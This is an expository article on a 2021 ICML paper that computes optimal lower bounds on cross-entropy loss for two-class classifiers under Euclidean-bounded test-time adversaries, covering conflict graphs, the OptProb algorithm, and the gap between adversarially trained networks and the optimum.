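# Bhagoji, Cullina, Sehwag and Mittal (2021) on the lowest cross-entropy loss possible under attack

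## What the paper asks: the lowest loss any classifier can reach under attack

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary images, but a small deliberate change, often one a person would not notice, can make a network choose the wrong class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*). These failures do not show how much better a defence could be. If a defended network still fails on a third of the attacked images, the network may be at fault, or the attacker may be so strong that no classifier could do better.

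In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) showed how to compute the lowest loss that any classifier can reach on a given two-class dataset against a given attacker. A loss is a number that measures how badly a classifier does. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021. Arjun Nitin Bhagoji, then in computer science at the University of Chicago, and Daniel Cullina, then in electrical and computer engineering at Pennsylvania State University, contributed equally. Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal were in electrical engineering at Princeton, where Bhagoji had completed his doctorate under Mittal in 2020. According to his CV (Bhagoji, 2026), Bhagoji has been an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay since February 2025.

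Such a limit is appealing because it does not depend on current attacks and defences. Bhagoji writes in *Research Statement* that these bounds "step away from an attack-defense arms race" and that they are tight, meaning that some classifier attains them.

### The adversary and the losses

A test-time adversary is an attacker who alters an input after training has finished. This adversary leaves the training data and the network's weights alone. It takes an input x with true class y and hands the classifier another input x̃, which it picks from a fixed set N(x), the neighbourhood of x. The theory requires only that the neighbourhood contain something. In the experiments it contains every image within Euclidean distance ε of the original:

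N(x) = { x̃ : ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ε }

The radius ε is the attack budget. An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 3 lets the adversary turn nine pixels from black to white, or shift every pixel by about 0.1. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised such distance limits as a model of real attackers, but they use them so that others can compare the results with existing work.

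A soft classifier h gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. On input x, it gives the true class y probability h(x)_y. Its predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over a dataset is the error rate. Cross-entropy loss is −ln h(x)_y. It is 0 when the true class gets probability 1 and about 0.693 when it gets ½, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

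The robust version of either loss is the loss on the worst input in each example's neighbourhood, averaged over the data. For cross-entropy, the worst input is the one where the classifier gives the true class its lowest probability. That lowest value is the correct-classification probability, q, and the example's robust cross-entropy loss is −ln q.

Suppose a dataset holds only two images, a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, and some classifier gives them these probabilities:

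| | True class, unaltered image | Lowest in the neighbourhood (q) | Cross-entropy, unaltered | Robust cross-entropy | Robust 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.916 | 1 |
| The 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.164 | 0.714 | 0.5 |

This classifier makes no mistakes without an attack, but its error rate under attack is one half. Its robust cross-entropy is 0.714, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a classifier that ignores the image and always outputs ½.

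### Why networks train on cross-entropy

Most people who use a classifier care about its error rate, but the error rate is hard to minimise directly in training. Networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training program works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes whether an answer is right, so the program cannot use the 0-1 loss to decide how to adjust them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, add that minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general even without an attacker, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Practitioners therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and cross-entropy is among the most common.

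A low surrogate loss limits the error rate. With two classes, a wrong answer means the classifier gave the true class a probability of at most ½, so each mistake has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2. The robust error rate is therefore at most the robust cross-entropy divided by ln 2. This bound is loose, because lowering the true class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 raises an example's cross-entropy by only 0.04 but turns a right answer into a wrong one. A network can have nearly the lowest possible cross-entropy and still make many more mistakes than necessary.

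Adversarial training applies the surrogate loss to attacked inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined the task as choosing the network's weights to minimise the average worst-case loss. For each batch, an attack called projected gradient descent changes the images in small steps that raise the loss, and moves an image back whenever a step takes it outside the allowed neighbourhood. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. The attack isn't guaranteed to find the worst input, but as evidence that it comes close, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that it reached similar losses.

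The loss in TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image plus a penalty for how far an attack moves the network's output, multiplied by a weight that the user sets. The penalty ignores the true label, because its target is the network's own output on the unaltered image. When Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, increasing the weight from 1 to 6 raised accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to 84.9%. Those tests limited the change to each pixel, not the Euclidean distance. Bhagoji and colleagues test TRADES at both weights. TRADES does not minimise robust cross-entropy itself, so there is less reason to expect it to reach the minimum they compute than there is with adversarial training.

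### The problem, exactly

Let P be the distribution of labelled examples. The quantity that Bhagoji and colleagues set out to find is

inf over h of E [ sup over x̃ in N(x) of −log h(x̃)_y ]

The formula reads from the inside out. For a fixed classifier h and a fixed example (x, y), the adversary picks the x̃ that makes the loss largest. E averages this loss over examples drawn from P, and the infimum is the lowest average that any h can reach. Because the adversary moves after the classifier is fixed, it can tailor each alteration to that classifier.

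The function h may be any measurable function. Measurability is a technical condition that ensures the averages are defined, and any function a computer could run satisfies it. With continuous data, the supremum may not be measurable. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from much the same group, points out that this problem does not arise for discrete data, the case considered here.

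Because h ranges over all functions, the minimum is a lower bound on the loss for every architecture. As Dai and colleagues explain, a network with a fixed architecture can represent only some functions, and the best of those cannot have a lower loss than the best of all functions. A better training method or more computing power cannot get below the bound either. When a network's loss is well above the minimum, some function does better, but the network may be unable to represent it, or training may be unable to find it.

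The optimal loss assumes an adversary that always finds the worst input, but a real attack on a trained network may miss it. Experiments may therefore slightly underestimate the network's loss under attack, so the true gap between that loss and the optimal loss is at least as large as the reported one.

In the experiments, P is the training set, with equal weight on every image. Bhagoji and colleagues use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They take classes 3 and 7 from each dataset, with 5,000 training images per class. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. The optimal loss is therefore exact for the 10,000 images used from each dataset, but applying it to new images would require further argument.

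For two equally frequent classes the answer must lie between 0 and ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Cross-entropy is never negative, which gives the floor. The ceiling comes from the classifier that always outputs ½: its loss is ln 2 on every input, altered or not, so no adversary can make it worse. (With unequal classes the ceiling drops. If nine examples in ten belong to one class, always answering 0.9 and 0.1 costs about 0.325.)

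The optimal loss can reach either end of its range. If the adversary's budget ε is zero and no image appears in both classes, a classifier can memorise every label and have a loss of 0. If the budget is so large that every 3 shares a reachable image with every 7, no classifier can do better than one that gives each class probability ½ on every image. The optimal loss never falls as ε grows, because a larger budget only adds to the adversary's options. Between these extremes, the loss depends on which neighbourhoods overlap. Bhagoji et al. record the overlaps in a conflict graph and compute the minimum loss from it.

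### The earlier bound on the error rate

Two years before, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had solved the corresponding problem for the 0-1 loss. Their tool was optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. Suppose a 3 and a 7 have overlapping neighbourhoods. The adversary can then turn both into the same image, and any classifier gets at most one of the two right. So they set the cost of moving a 3 onto a 7 at 0 if the neighbourhoods overlap and at 1 if they do not. Writing C for the lowest average cost of moving one class onto the other, they proved that, for equally frequent classes,

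lowest possible error rate = (1 − C) / 2

Finding C on a finite dataset means pairing the images of the two classes so that as many pairs as possible overlap. If each class has 2,000 images and the best pairing contains 600 overlapping pairs, the other 1,400 pairs count 1 each, so C is 1,400/2,000, or 0.7. The lowest possible error rate is then 0.15, which is 600 mistakes in 4,000 images, one for each overlapping pair. The theorem also covers continuous distributions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also uses optimal transport to bound the error of all classifiers and graph matching to find the best attack.

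Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal then compared the bound with adversarially trained networks. They used the same three datasets and the same two classes, with 2,000 training images per class and an attack budget measured in Euclidean distance. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their error rates exceeded the minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

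The two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and horses, lie further apart than those of the other datasets, in the sense that an adversary needs a much larger budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Yet training broke down on CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget of the three. It was still possible to tell cats and horses apart at that budget, so the network must have failed for some other reason.

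The 2019 comparison scored networks on error rate, but the networks had trained on cross-entropy. Perhaps they had minimized cross-entropy well, and the gap arose only because cross-entropy is a loose surrogate for error rate. The 2019 result could not settle this because nobody knew the lowest cross-entropy possible under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues describe their 2021 paper as the first to give an explicit method for finding that minimum, with numerical results.

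The introduction to the published version raises the question of whether the gap comes solely from the surrogate loss or whether there is "a more fundamental barrier to robustness". (The introduction to the April 2021 preprint lacks that sentence, but it already reports the comparison between the two losses.) If trained networks reach the lowest possible cross-entropy and still make too many errors, the surrogate is the cause. If they do not reach it, something else is also wrong. The optimal loss already accounts for overlap between the classes, so this other problem would have to lie in what the networks can represent or in how they train.

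## How the optimal probabilities are computed

The optimal loss is the minimum over every possible function on images, and there are too many functions to try one by one. Bhagoji and colleagues reduce the problem to choosing one number for each training example, the probability q that it is classified correctly.

### The conflict graph

The limits on q come from the conflict graph, in which each labelled example is a point, or vertex. An edge joins two vertices if they belong to different classes and their neighbourhoods overlap. With a Euclidean budget ε, the neighbourhoods overlap exactly when the two images are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can then change either one into the image halfway between them. Two 3s never share an edge, since making them look alike creates no doubt about the label. Every edge therefore joins an example of one class to an example of the other, so the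 graph is bipartite.

Suppose an edge joins a 3, called u, and a 7, called v. Some image x̃ lies in both neighbourhoods, and on x̃ the classifier's two probabilities add up to 1. Since q_u is the lowest probability of "3" anywhere in u's neighbourhood, it is at most the probability of "3" at x̃. In the same way, q_v is at most the probability of "7" at x̃. Adding the two gives

q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge uv

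Each q must also lie between 0 and 1. Every classifier obeys these constraints, but the bound is exact only if any list of numbers obeying them can also be achieved by some classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues prove this by constructing the classifier. At an image x̃, it gives "3" the largest q among the training 3s whose neighbourhoods contain x̃, or 0 if there are none, and gives "7" the rest. Every 3 then gets at least its own q throughout its neighbourhood. The same holds for every 7. If an image lies in the neighbourhood of a 7 called v, each 3 whose neighbourhood also contains that image conflicts with v, so its q is at most 1 − q_v. The classifier therefore gives "3" at most 1 − q_v at that image, which leaves at least q_v for "7".

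This classifier would not be useful in practice, because it assigns probability 1 to 7 for any image out of reach of the training 3s. But it only has to exist for the bound to be tight.

### The convex program

The optimal loss is therefore the answer to a much smaller problem:

minimise −Σ p_v ln q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 for every vertex v and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge uv

Here p_v is the weight of example v, which is 1/10,000 in the experiments. The problem has 10,000 unknowns and, at large budgets, up to 25 million edges. It is convex because −ln q curves upward everywhere and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

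The constraints do not depend on the loss, so the same method works for other losses based on the probability of the true class. Maximising Σ p_v q_v under the same constraints gives the highest possible accuracy under attack, and therefore the minimum error rate from the 2019 paper.

Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this minimum is the same quantity as graph entropy, which János Körner defined in 1973 while studying a coding problem in information theory. In that problem, a source emits random symbols, and a receiver must be able to tell certain pairs of symbols apart. A graph has an edge between each such pair, and symbols with no edge between them may share a codeword. Graph entropy is the smallest number of bits per symbol that suffices for long messages.

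*Entropy and Graphs* (2013) also gives a definition of graph entropy that is closer to classification. It uses independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges among them. In a conflict graph, an independent set is a group of examples that a single classifier can get right whatever the adversary does. Take a weighted average of independent sets, and let a_v be the total weight of the sets that contain v. Graph entropy is the minimum of Σ p_v log(1/a_v) over all such averages. Cardinal, Fiorini and colleagues (2009) note in *Sorting under Partial Information (without the Ellipsoid Algorithm)* that, in a bipartite graph, the possible vectors a are exactly those that satisfy the edge constraints. The two minima therefore agree, except that information theorists usually take logarithms to base 2.

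### The OptProb algorithm

General-purpose solvers can solve this program in principle, but Bhagoji and colleagues found them far too slow on real datasets, so they wrote an algorithm called OptProb. It uses the two-sided structure of the graph.

The algorithm builds on a case that is easy to solve by hand. If every example in class A conflicts with every example in class B, all the As should get the same probability g and all the Bs should get 1 − g. The loss is then −P(A) ln g − P(B) ln(1 − g), where P(A) and P(B) are the total weights of the classes. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), the share of A in the data. OptProb starts with this answer as a guess, even though most conflict graphs have many edges missing, and then checks whether it is right:

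1. Give each example in A the probability P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), and each example in B the probability P(B) / (P(A) + P(B)). Call the guess for example v g_v.
2. Give each example the weight p_v / g_v. This measures how much the example stands to gain: raising its probability slightly above the guess, by δ, lowers the total loss by about δ p_v / g_v.
3. Find the independent set with the largest total weight.
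4. If that total is no more than P(A) + P(B), keep the guess and stop. Otherwise split the examples into two smaller problems and run the algorithm on each.

The threshold in step 4 is the score of the guess, since Σ (p_v / g_v) g_v is the sum of the p_v. The test uses a straight-line approximation to the logarithm. A logarithm never rises above its tangent lines, so the approximation never underestimates an improvement, and if it shows none, there is none. Testing only independent sets is enough because, in a bipartite graph, the straight-line problem has an optimal solution consisting only of 0s and 1s.

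If some independent set S beats the threshold, its members should get more than the guess and the other examples less. OptProb therefore splits the graph into two problems, one with the As inside S and the Bs outside S, and the other with the As outside S and the Bs inside S. The split ignores edges between the two groups, but their constraints still hold. S is independent, so these edges can only join an A outside S to a B outside S. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that both of these examples end up at or below their guesses, which add up to 1. Each new problem has fewer examples than the old one, so the process must end.

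On a bipartite graph, step 3 is equivalent to a maximum-flow problem, which means finding how much liquid can pass through a network of pipes. It would be intractable on a general graph. In this network, a pipe runs from a source to each A and from each B to a drain, with capacities equal to the weights in step 2. Pipes of unlimited capacity run along the edges of the graph. The network's bottleneck identifies the lightest set of examples that touches every edge, and the remaining examples form the heaviest independent set.

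### Six examples worked through

For instance, a graph might have six examples of weight 1/6 each, with a1, a2 and a3 in one class and b1, b2 and b3 in the other. Its edges are a1b1, a2b1, a3b1, a3b2 and a3b3, so a3 conflicts with every b and b1 conflicts with every a.

The classes have equal weight, so the first guess is ½ for every example. Each example's weight in step 2 is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. The set {a1, a2, b2, b3} contains no edge and has a total weight of 4/3, which is above the threshold of 1, so the guess fails. OptProb then groups a1 and a2 with b1, and b2 and b3 with a3, where b1 and a3 are the examples outside the set.

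In the group {a1, a2, b1}, class a has two thirds of the weight, so the new guess is 2/3 for a1 and a2, and 1/3 for b1. The step 2 weights are now 1/4 for each a and 1/2 for b1, and the threshold is the group's total weight, 1/2. The heaviest independent sets, {a1, a2} and {b1}, both weigh exactly 1/2, so the algorithm keeps the guess. The other group is symmetric, with 1/3 for a3 and 2/3 for b2 and b3. Neither group contains the edge a3b1, but the probabilities at its ends add up to only 2/3, which is within the limit of 1.

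| Example | Conflicts with | First guess | Final q | −ln q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.405 |
| a2 | b1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.405 |
| a3 | b1, b2, b3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.099 |
| b1 | a1, a2, a3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.099 |
| b2 | a3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.405 |
| b3 | a3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.405 |

The average loss is 0.637, down from 0.693 for the first guess. A classifier that minimized only its error rate would misclassify a3 and b1 to get the other four right. Under cross-entropy, assigning zero probability to an example's correct class gives an infinite loss, so a3 and b1 keep a probability of 1/3.

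OptProb also returns a proof, called a dual certificate, that 0.637 is the minimum. It assigns a number z to each edge: ¼ to a1b1, a2b1, a3b2 and a3b3, and 0 to a3b1. Bhagoji and colleagues interpret z as the adversary's best strategy. For example, the ¼ on a1b1 means that a quarter of the time, the classifier receives an image that both a1 and b1 can become. The adversary always turns a1 into this image, which accounts for 1/6, and turns b1 into it half the time, which accounts for the other 1/12. The rest of the time, it turns b1 into an image that a2 can also become.

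When the classifier receives the image shared by a1 and b1, the true class is therefore a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.637, which it gets by outputting those probabilities. The other three shared images give the same loss. The adversary can choose this attack before seeing the classifier, and no classifier can get below 0.637 against it. Since the probabilities in the table reach 0.637 against every attack, neither the classifier nor the adversary can do better.

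The certificate also makes it easy to check OptProb's output without rerunning it. The probabilities must satisfy the edge constraints, the z values must be non-negative and add up to the total weight of the data, and each example's q times the sum of z over its edges must equal its weight. For b1 this gives 1/3 × (¼ + ¼) = 1/6, as required. (In larger problems, z also has an entry for each single example, which is the weight that the adversary leaves unaltered.)

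### An older result about blocks

The solution to the six-point example consists of two blocks, and within a block each example's probability is its class's share of the weight. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that OptProb's solution always has this form. If block i contains the examples A_i from one class and B_i from the other, then

q_u = P(A_i) / P(A_i ∪ B_i) for u in A_i, and q_v = P(B_i) / P(A_i ∪ B_i) for v in B_i

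An example with no conflicts ends up in a block that contains only its own class, and gets probability 1.

Information theorists had known about this structure since the 1980s. *Entropy and Graphs* attributes the theorem, for bipartite graphs with any weights, to Körner and Marton (1988) in *Graphs that Split Entropies*. The proof in *Entropy and Graphs* also uses maximum flow and puts weights on the edges, much like OptProb's certificate. Cardinal and colleagues describe the same result for equal weights, along with the formula for the best probabilities. Bhagoji and colleagues cite Körner's 1973 paper but not Körner and Marton (1988).

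The older method finds the blocks one at a time. It looks for the group of As that is heaviest relative to the Bs it conflicts with, makes that group and those Bs a block, removes them and repeats the search on the remaining points. In the six-point example, a1 and a2 together weigh twice as much as b1, the only B they conflict with, and no other group of As has a higher ratio. The first block is therefore {a1, a2, b1} and the second is {a3, b2, b3}, the same two that OptProb finds.

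Cardinal and colleagues used this method to help sort a list when some of the comparisons are already known. For the special kind of bipartite graph in that problem, they find each block by guessing the highest ratio, testing the guess with a maximum-flow computation and narrowing the range. OptProb needs only one flow computation before it splits a problem or stops. The form of the solution was already known, so the main novelties of the 2021 paper are the connection to attacks on classifiers and this way of splitting the graph.

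### Run times

In the worst case, each split removes only one vertex, so Bhagoji and colleagues estimate that a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges needs up to |V| rounds. Each round takes on the order of |V||E| log(|V|²/|E|) steps with a fast flow algorithm, by their estimate. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of images, because the share of conflicting pairs depends on the budget and hardly on the sample size.

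In practice, OptProb runs much faster than its worst case suggests. It takes tens of seconds on the benchmark datasets, using the maximum-flow routine in SciPy, a standard Python library. Bhagoji and colleagues compared it with the general convex solver in another library, CVXOPT, averaging the times over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, OptProb was up to 3,000 times faster. They stopped any run that reached 10,000 seconds, and the general solver reached this limit at every budget above 5.6. Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were similar. The comparison shows how much time exploiting the bipartite structure can save, but they did not test the 1988 method, so it does not show whether OptProb is faster than a good implementation of that method.

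Their published code, *log loss lower bounds*, takes a dataset, two classes, a number of images and a budget. It computes the optimal loss and saves the optimal probability of each example.

### More classes and other losses

With three or more classes, a list of conflicting pairs is no longer enough to determine the optimal probabilities. Suppose three examples from different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. The same pairs conflict whether the budget is 1.1 or 1.2, but the lowest possible loss differs. With a budget of 1.1, each pair of neighbourhoods overlaps, but no point lies in all three, because the centre of the triangle is about 1.155 from each corner. A classifier can then give each example's correct class probability ½, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With a budget of 1.2, the adversary can move all three examples to the centre, where the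 probabilities of their classes must add up to at most 1. The best classifier gives each class 1/3, and the loss rises to ln 3 ≈ 1.099.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the program to any number of classes. It still minimises the average of −ln q, but whenever the neighbourhoods of a set of examples from different classes all share a point, the probabilities of those examples must add up to at most 1. With two classes, this is the edge constraint. The theory also covers continuous data, and adversaries who are penalised according to how far they move an image instead of being limited to a fixed maximum distance.

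OptProb cannot be applied directly to this setting because it relies on the linear problem having an optimal solution made up of 0s and 1s. In the triangle with budget 1.1, the three probabilities can add up to at most 1.5, with ½ for each example, while a solution of 0s and 1s can include only one example, for a total of 1.

The number of constraints is also a problem. García Trillos and García Trillos tested their program on the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 with just 50 images of each. This gives 15,000 pairs of images from different classes, but 6.25 million ways to choose one image from every class. They therefore considered only sets of up to two or three examples. Dropping constraints can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound, though it may be below the true minimum. In the triangle with budget 1.2, a program limited to pairs would give 0.693 instead of 1.099.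 On the MNIST images, the limit made little difference at small budgets.

For other losses, García Trillos and García Trillos keep the constraints and change only the quantity to minimise. They study a family of losses with a parameter α,

loss = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

At α = 0 the loss is 1 − q, the natural version of the 0-1 loss for soft classifiers, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the cross-entropy −ln q. The loss never falls as α rises from 0 to 1, so a minimum computed for a smaller α is also a valid lower bound on the cross-entropy, though usually a looser one. Such a bound is useful when the cross-entropy program is too hard to solve. The solver did not converge for cross-entropy in some MNIST tests at large budgets, where the adversary could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

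García Trillos and García Trillos build on optimal transport. They write that this framework had been restricted, "to our knowledge, to the 0-1 loss", and that there had been little discussion of how to compute sharp bounds for losses such as cross-entropy. They cite the 2019 paper and the 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues, but not the 2021 paper, which had already solved the cross-entropy problem for two classes and discrete data.

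## How far trained networks fall short, and why

Bhagoji and colleagues measured two standard training methods, adversarial training and TRADES, against the optimal loss. For each dataset, they used each method to train a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to tell class 3 from class 7, using both weights for TRADES. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's 2020 package of attacks, which researchers use as a common test. The main comparison uses the training images because the optimal loss is exact only for those.

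The optimal loss stays at zero until the budget reaches about 3 on MNIST and about 4 on CIFAR-10. The second figure is higher because images of different classes lie further apart in CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues later measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The class averages run from 4.3 to 7.1 on MNIST and from 8.2 to 10.9 on CIFAR-10.

As long as there are no conflicts, a very simple program can label every altered training image correctly by copying the label of the nearest training image. An altered 3 is within ε of its original, and every 7 is more than 2ε from that original. The altered image is therefore more than ε from every 7, so its nearest neighbour is a 3.

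At larger budgets some loss is unavoidable. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 4.6, adversarial training reached a robust cross-entropy of 0.349, compared with an optimum of 0.305. At 5.0 it reached 0.451, compared with 0.401. (These figures are labelled robust accuracy in the caption of the published table but discussed as losses in the text.) Always predicting a probability of ½ gives a loss of 0.693, so at 5.0 adversarial training got about 83% of the way from that baseline to the optimum.

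TRADES did worse than adversarial training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although earlier tests at smaller attack budgets had favoured it. Trained networks fell short of the optimum by far more in error rate than in cross-entropy, even at moderate budgets. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy gap was also large.

### Is the surrogate loss to blame?

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that using cross-entropy as a surrogate loss cannot be the only reason for the excess errors seen in 2019, because the networks also fail to reach the lowest possible cross-entropy loss.

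This shows that training has a second fault, but not that the fault causes any errors. In the six-point example, a classifier could have correct-classification probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of the optimal 2/3 and 1/3. Its loss would be 0.646, above the minimum of 0.637, but it would make the same two mistakes as the best classifier.

The budgets at which the optimal loss is zero provide a firmer argument. A network that reached zero cross-entropy there would make no mistakes, and a network close to zero would make few, because each mistake costs at least ln 2. Any errors at those budgets therefore mean that the network has missed the cross-entropy minimum. In 2019, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 broke down far below the budget of about 4 at which the optimum leaves zero. The looseness of cross-entropy as a surrogate cannot explain that failure. (Some other surrogate might still be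 easier to minimise.)

The surrogate matters more at larger budgets. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, a cross-entropy of 0.401 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 0.401/ln 2, or 58%, which is higher than the error rate from guessing. The gap in error rate is larger than the gap in cross-entropy, and Bhagoji and colleagues take this as a sign that the surrogate causes some of the shortfall. However, the two gaps are hard to compare because the losses have different scales. Ties show more directly how a loose surrogate can lead to needless errors.

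### Thresholds and ties

The optimal probabilities for cross-entropy also give the lowest possible error rate. An example counts as right if its q is above ½ and wrong if it is below. In the six-point example, this threshold gets a3 and b1 wrong, for an error rate of 1/3. No classifier can do better, because a1 conflicts with b1 and a3 conflicts with b2, so at least one example in each pair must be wrong. In general, the threshold gets the heavier class in each block right and the lighter one wrong. The adversary can match all of the lighter class's weight with conflicting examples from the heavier class, so every classifier gets at least that much weight wrong.

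If q is exactly ½, the threshold does not determine the class. Two conflicting examples cannot both be classified correctly, but counting both as wrong overstates the minimum error rate. Bhagoji and colleagues assign all examples with q = ½ to class 1, which classifies one example in each conflicting pair correctly and reproduces the minimum error rates from 2019.

Cross-entropy does not force a trained network to break ties so consistently. Suppose a dataset holds one 3 and one 7, equally likely, and their neighbourhoods share two images. The lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The lowest possible error rate is ½, which a classifier gets by always answering "3". Now suppose a network gives "3" a probability of 0.51 on the first shared image, 0.49 on the second and ½ everywhere else. The adversary turns the 3 into the second image and the 7 into the first. The network gives each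 true class a probability of 0.49, so it gets both wrong:

| Probability of "3" on the two shared images | Robust cross-entropy | Robust error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.713 | 1 |
| 0.501 and 0.499 | 0.695 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | infinite | ½ |
| Lowest possible | 0.693 | ½ |

A classifier's cross-entropy can be arbitrarily close to the minimum while its error rate stays at 1. A classifier that always answers "3" with certainty has the lowest possible error rate but an infinite cross-entropy.

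Without ties, a low enough cross-entropy guarantees the lowest error rate. In the six-point example, any classifier with a robust cross-entropy below 0.665 gets a1, a2, b2 and b3 right. A classifier that gets a1 wrong must give it a q of ½ or less. Giving a1, a2 and b1 a q of ½ each does this with the smallest increase in average loss, from 0.637 to 0.665.

As the attack budget grows, the optimal probabilities for more examples are tied at ½, until all of them are. This could explain part of the large gap in error rate, but Bhagoji and colleagues do not report how many examples get probabilities close to ½ from their trained networks.

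### When minimising a surrogate also minimises errors

A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its minimum always drives the error rate to its minimum too, whatever the data distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, worked out which surrogates have this property under attack. They write a surrogate as φ(α), where the score α is positive for a right answer and grows with the network's confidence. Two-class cross-entropy is φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)). Under mild assumptions, a surrogate is consistent under attack exactly when

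inf over α of [φ(α) + φ(−α)] / 2 < φ(0)

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class. The right side is the loss from a score of zero, which favours neither class. The condition therefore requires that some score favouring one class give a lower average loss than a score of zero. For cross-entropy both sides equal ln 2, so the condition fails. Meunier and colleagues had shown in 2022 that every other convex surrogate fails too, although many are consistent when there is no attacker.

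The counterexample that Frank and Niles-Weed adapt from Meunier and colleagues works like the two-image example above. Both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the adversary can move any point in it to any other. A classifier scores the centre 1/n and every other point −1/n. As n grows, the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, but the adversary can always make the classifier wrong.

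The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), is one surrogate that passes the test. A score of zero has a loss of 1. A confident choice has a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, which averages ½ on an evenly balanced input. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that when this loss is close to its minimum, the error rate is proportionally close to its own minimum. But the loss is flat for scores below 0 and above ρ, so examples with those scores contribute nothing to the gradient.

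Failures of consistency may be rare in practice. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites a result by Frank (2025) for data with a probability density, which means no single input has positive probability. For such data, minimising a surrogate loss works under attack if the classifier with the lowest error is "unique up to degeneracy". Roughly, this means that one can combine two best classifiers, using one in some regions and the other elsewhere, without raising the error rate.

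A finite training set has no density, so Frank's theorem does not cover the 2021 experiments, but the small examples follow the same pattern. With the 3 and the 7, "always 3" and "always 7" are both best classifiers, but a classifier that follows one on the first shared image and the other on the second can get everything wrong. In the six-point example, every best classifier gets the same four examples right.

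### Limited networks or poor training

Apart from the surrogate, either the network's limits or poor training could be at fault, and the gap alone cannot show which. Bhagoji and colleagues varied the size of the network and its activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between layers. They tested more than 15 activation functions and found no significant improvement over the standard one, ReLU. The appendix to their preprint gives these figures:

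| Dataset and budget | Network | Robust cross-entropy on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 5.0 | ResNet-18 | 0.451 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5.0 | ResNet-50 | 0.387 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5.0 | ResNet-101 | 0.422 |
| MNIST, 3.0 | ResNet-18 with ReLU | 0.106 |
| MNIST, 3.0 | ResNet-18 with Leaky ReLU | 0.103 |
| MNIST, 3.0 | ResNet-18 with SELU | 0.704 |
| MNIST, 3.0 | ResNet-18 with ELU | 1.056 |
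| MNIST, 3.0 | ResNet-18 with Tanh | 13.012 |

The introduction's claim that activation functions have a negligible effect holds only for improvements. Networks with SELU, ELU or Tanh did worse than a classifier that always outputs ½. Any of these networks could output ½ if its final layer were all zeros, so in these three cases training failed to find a much better function that the network could represent. This argument does not apply to ReLU, which did far better than the ½ baseline.

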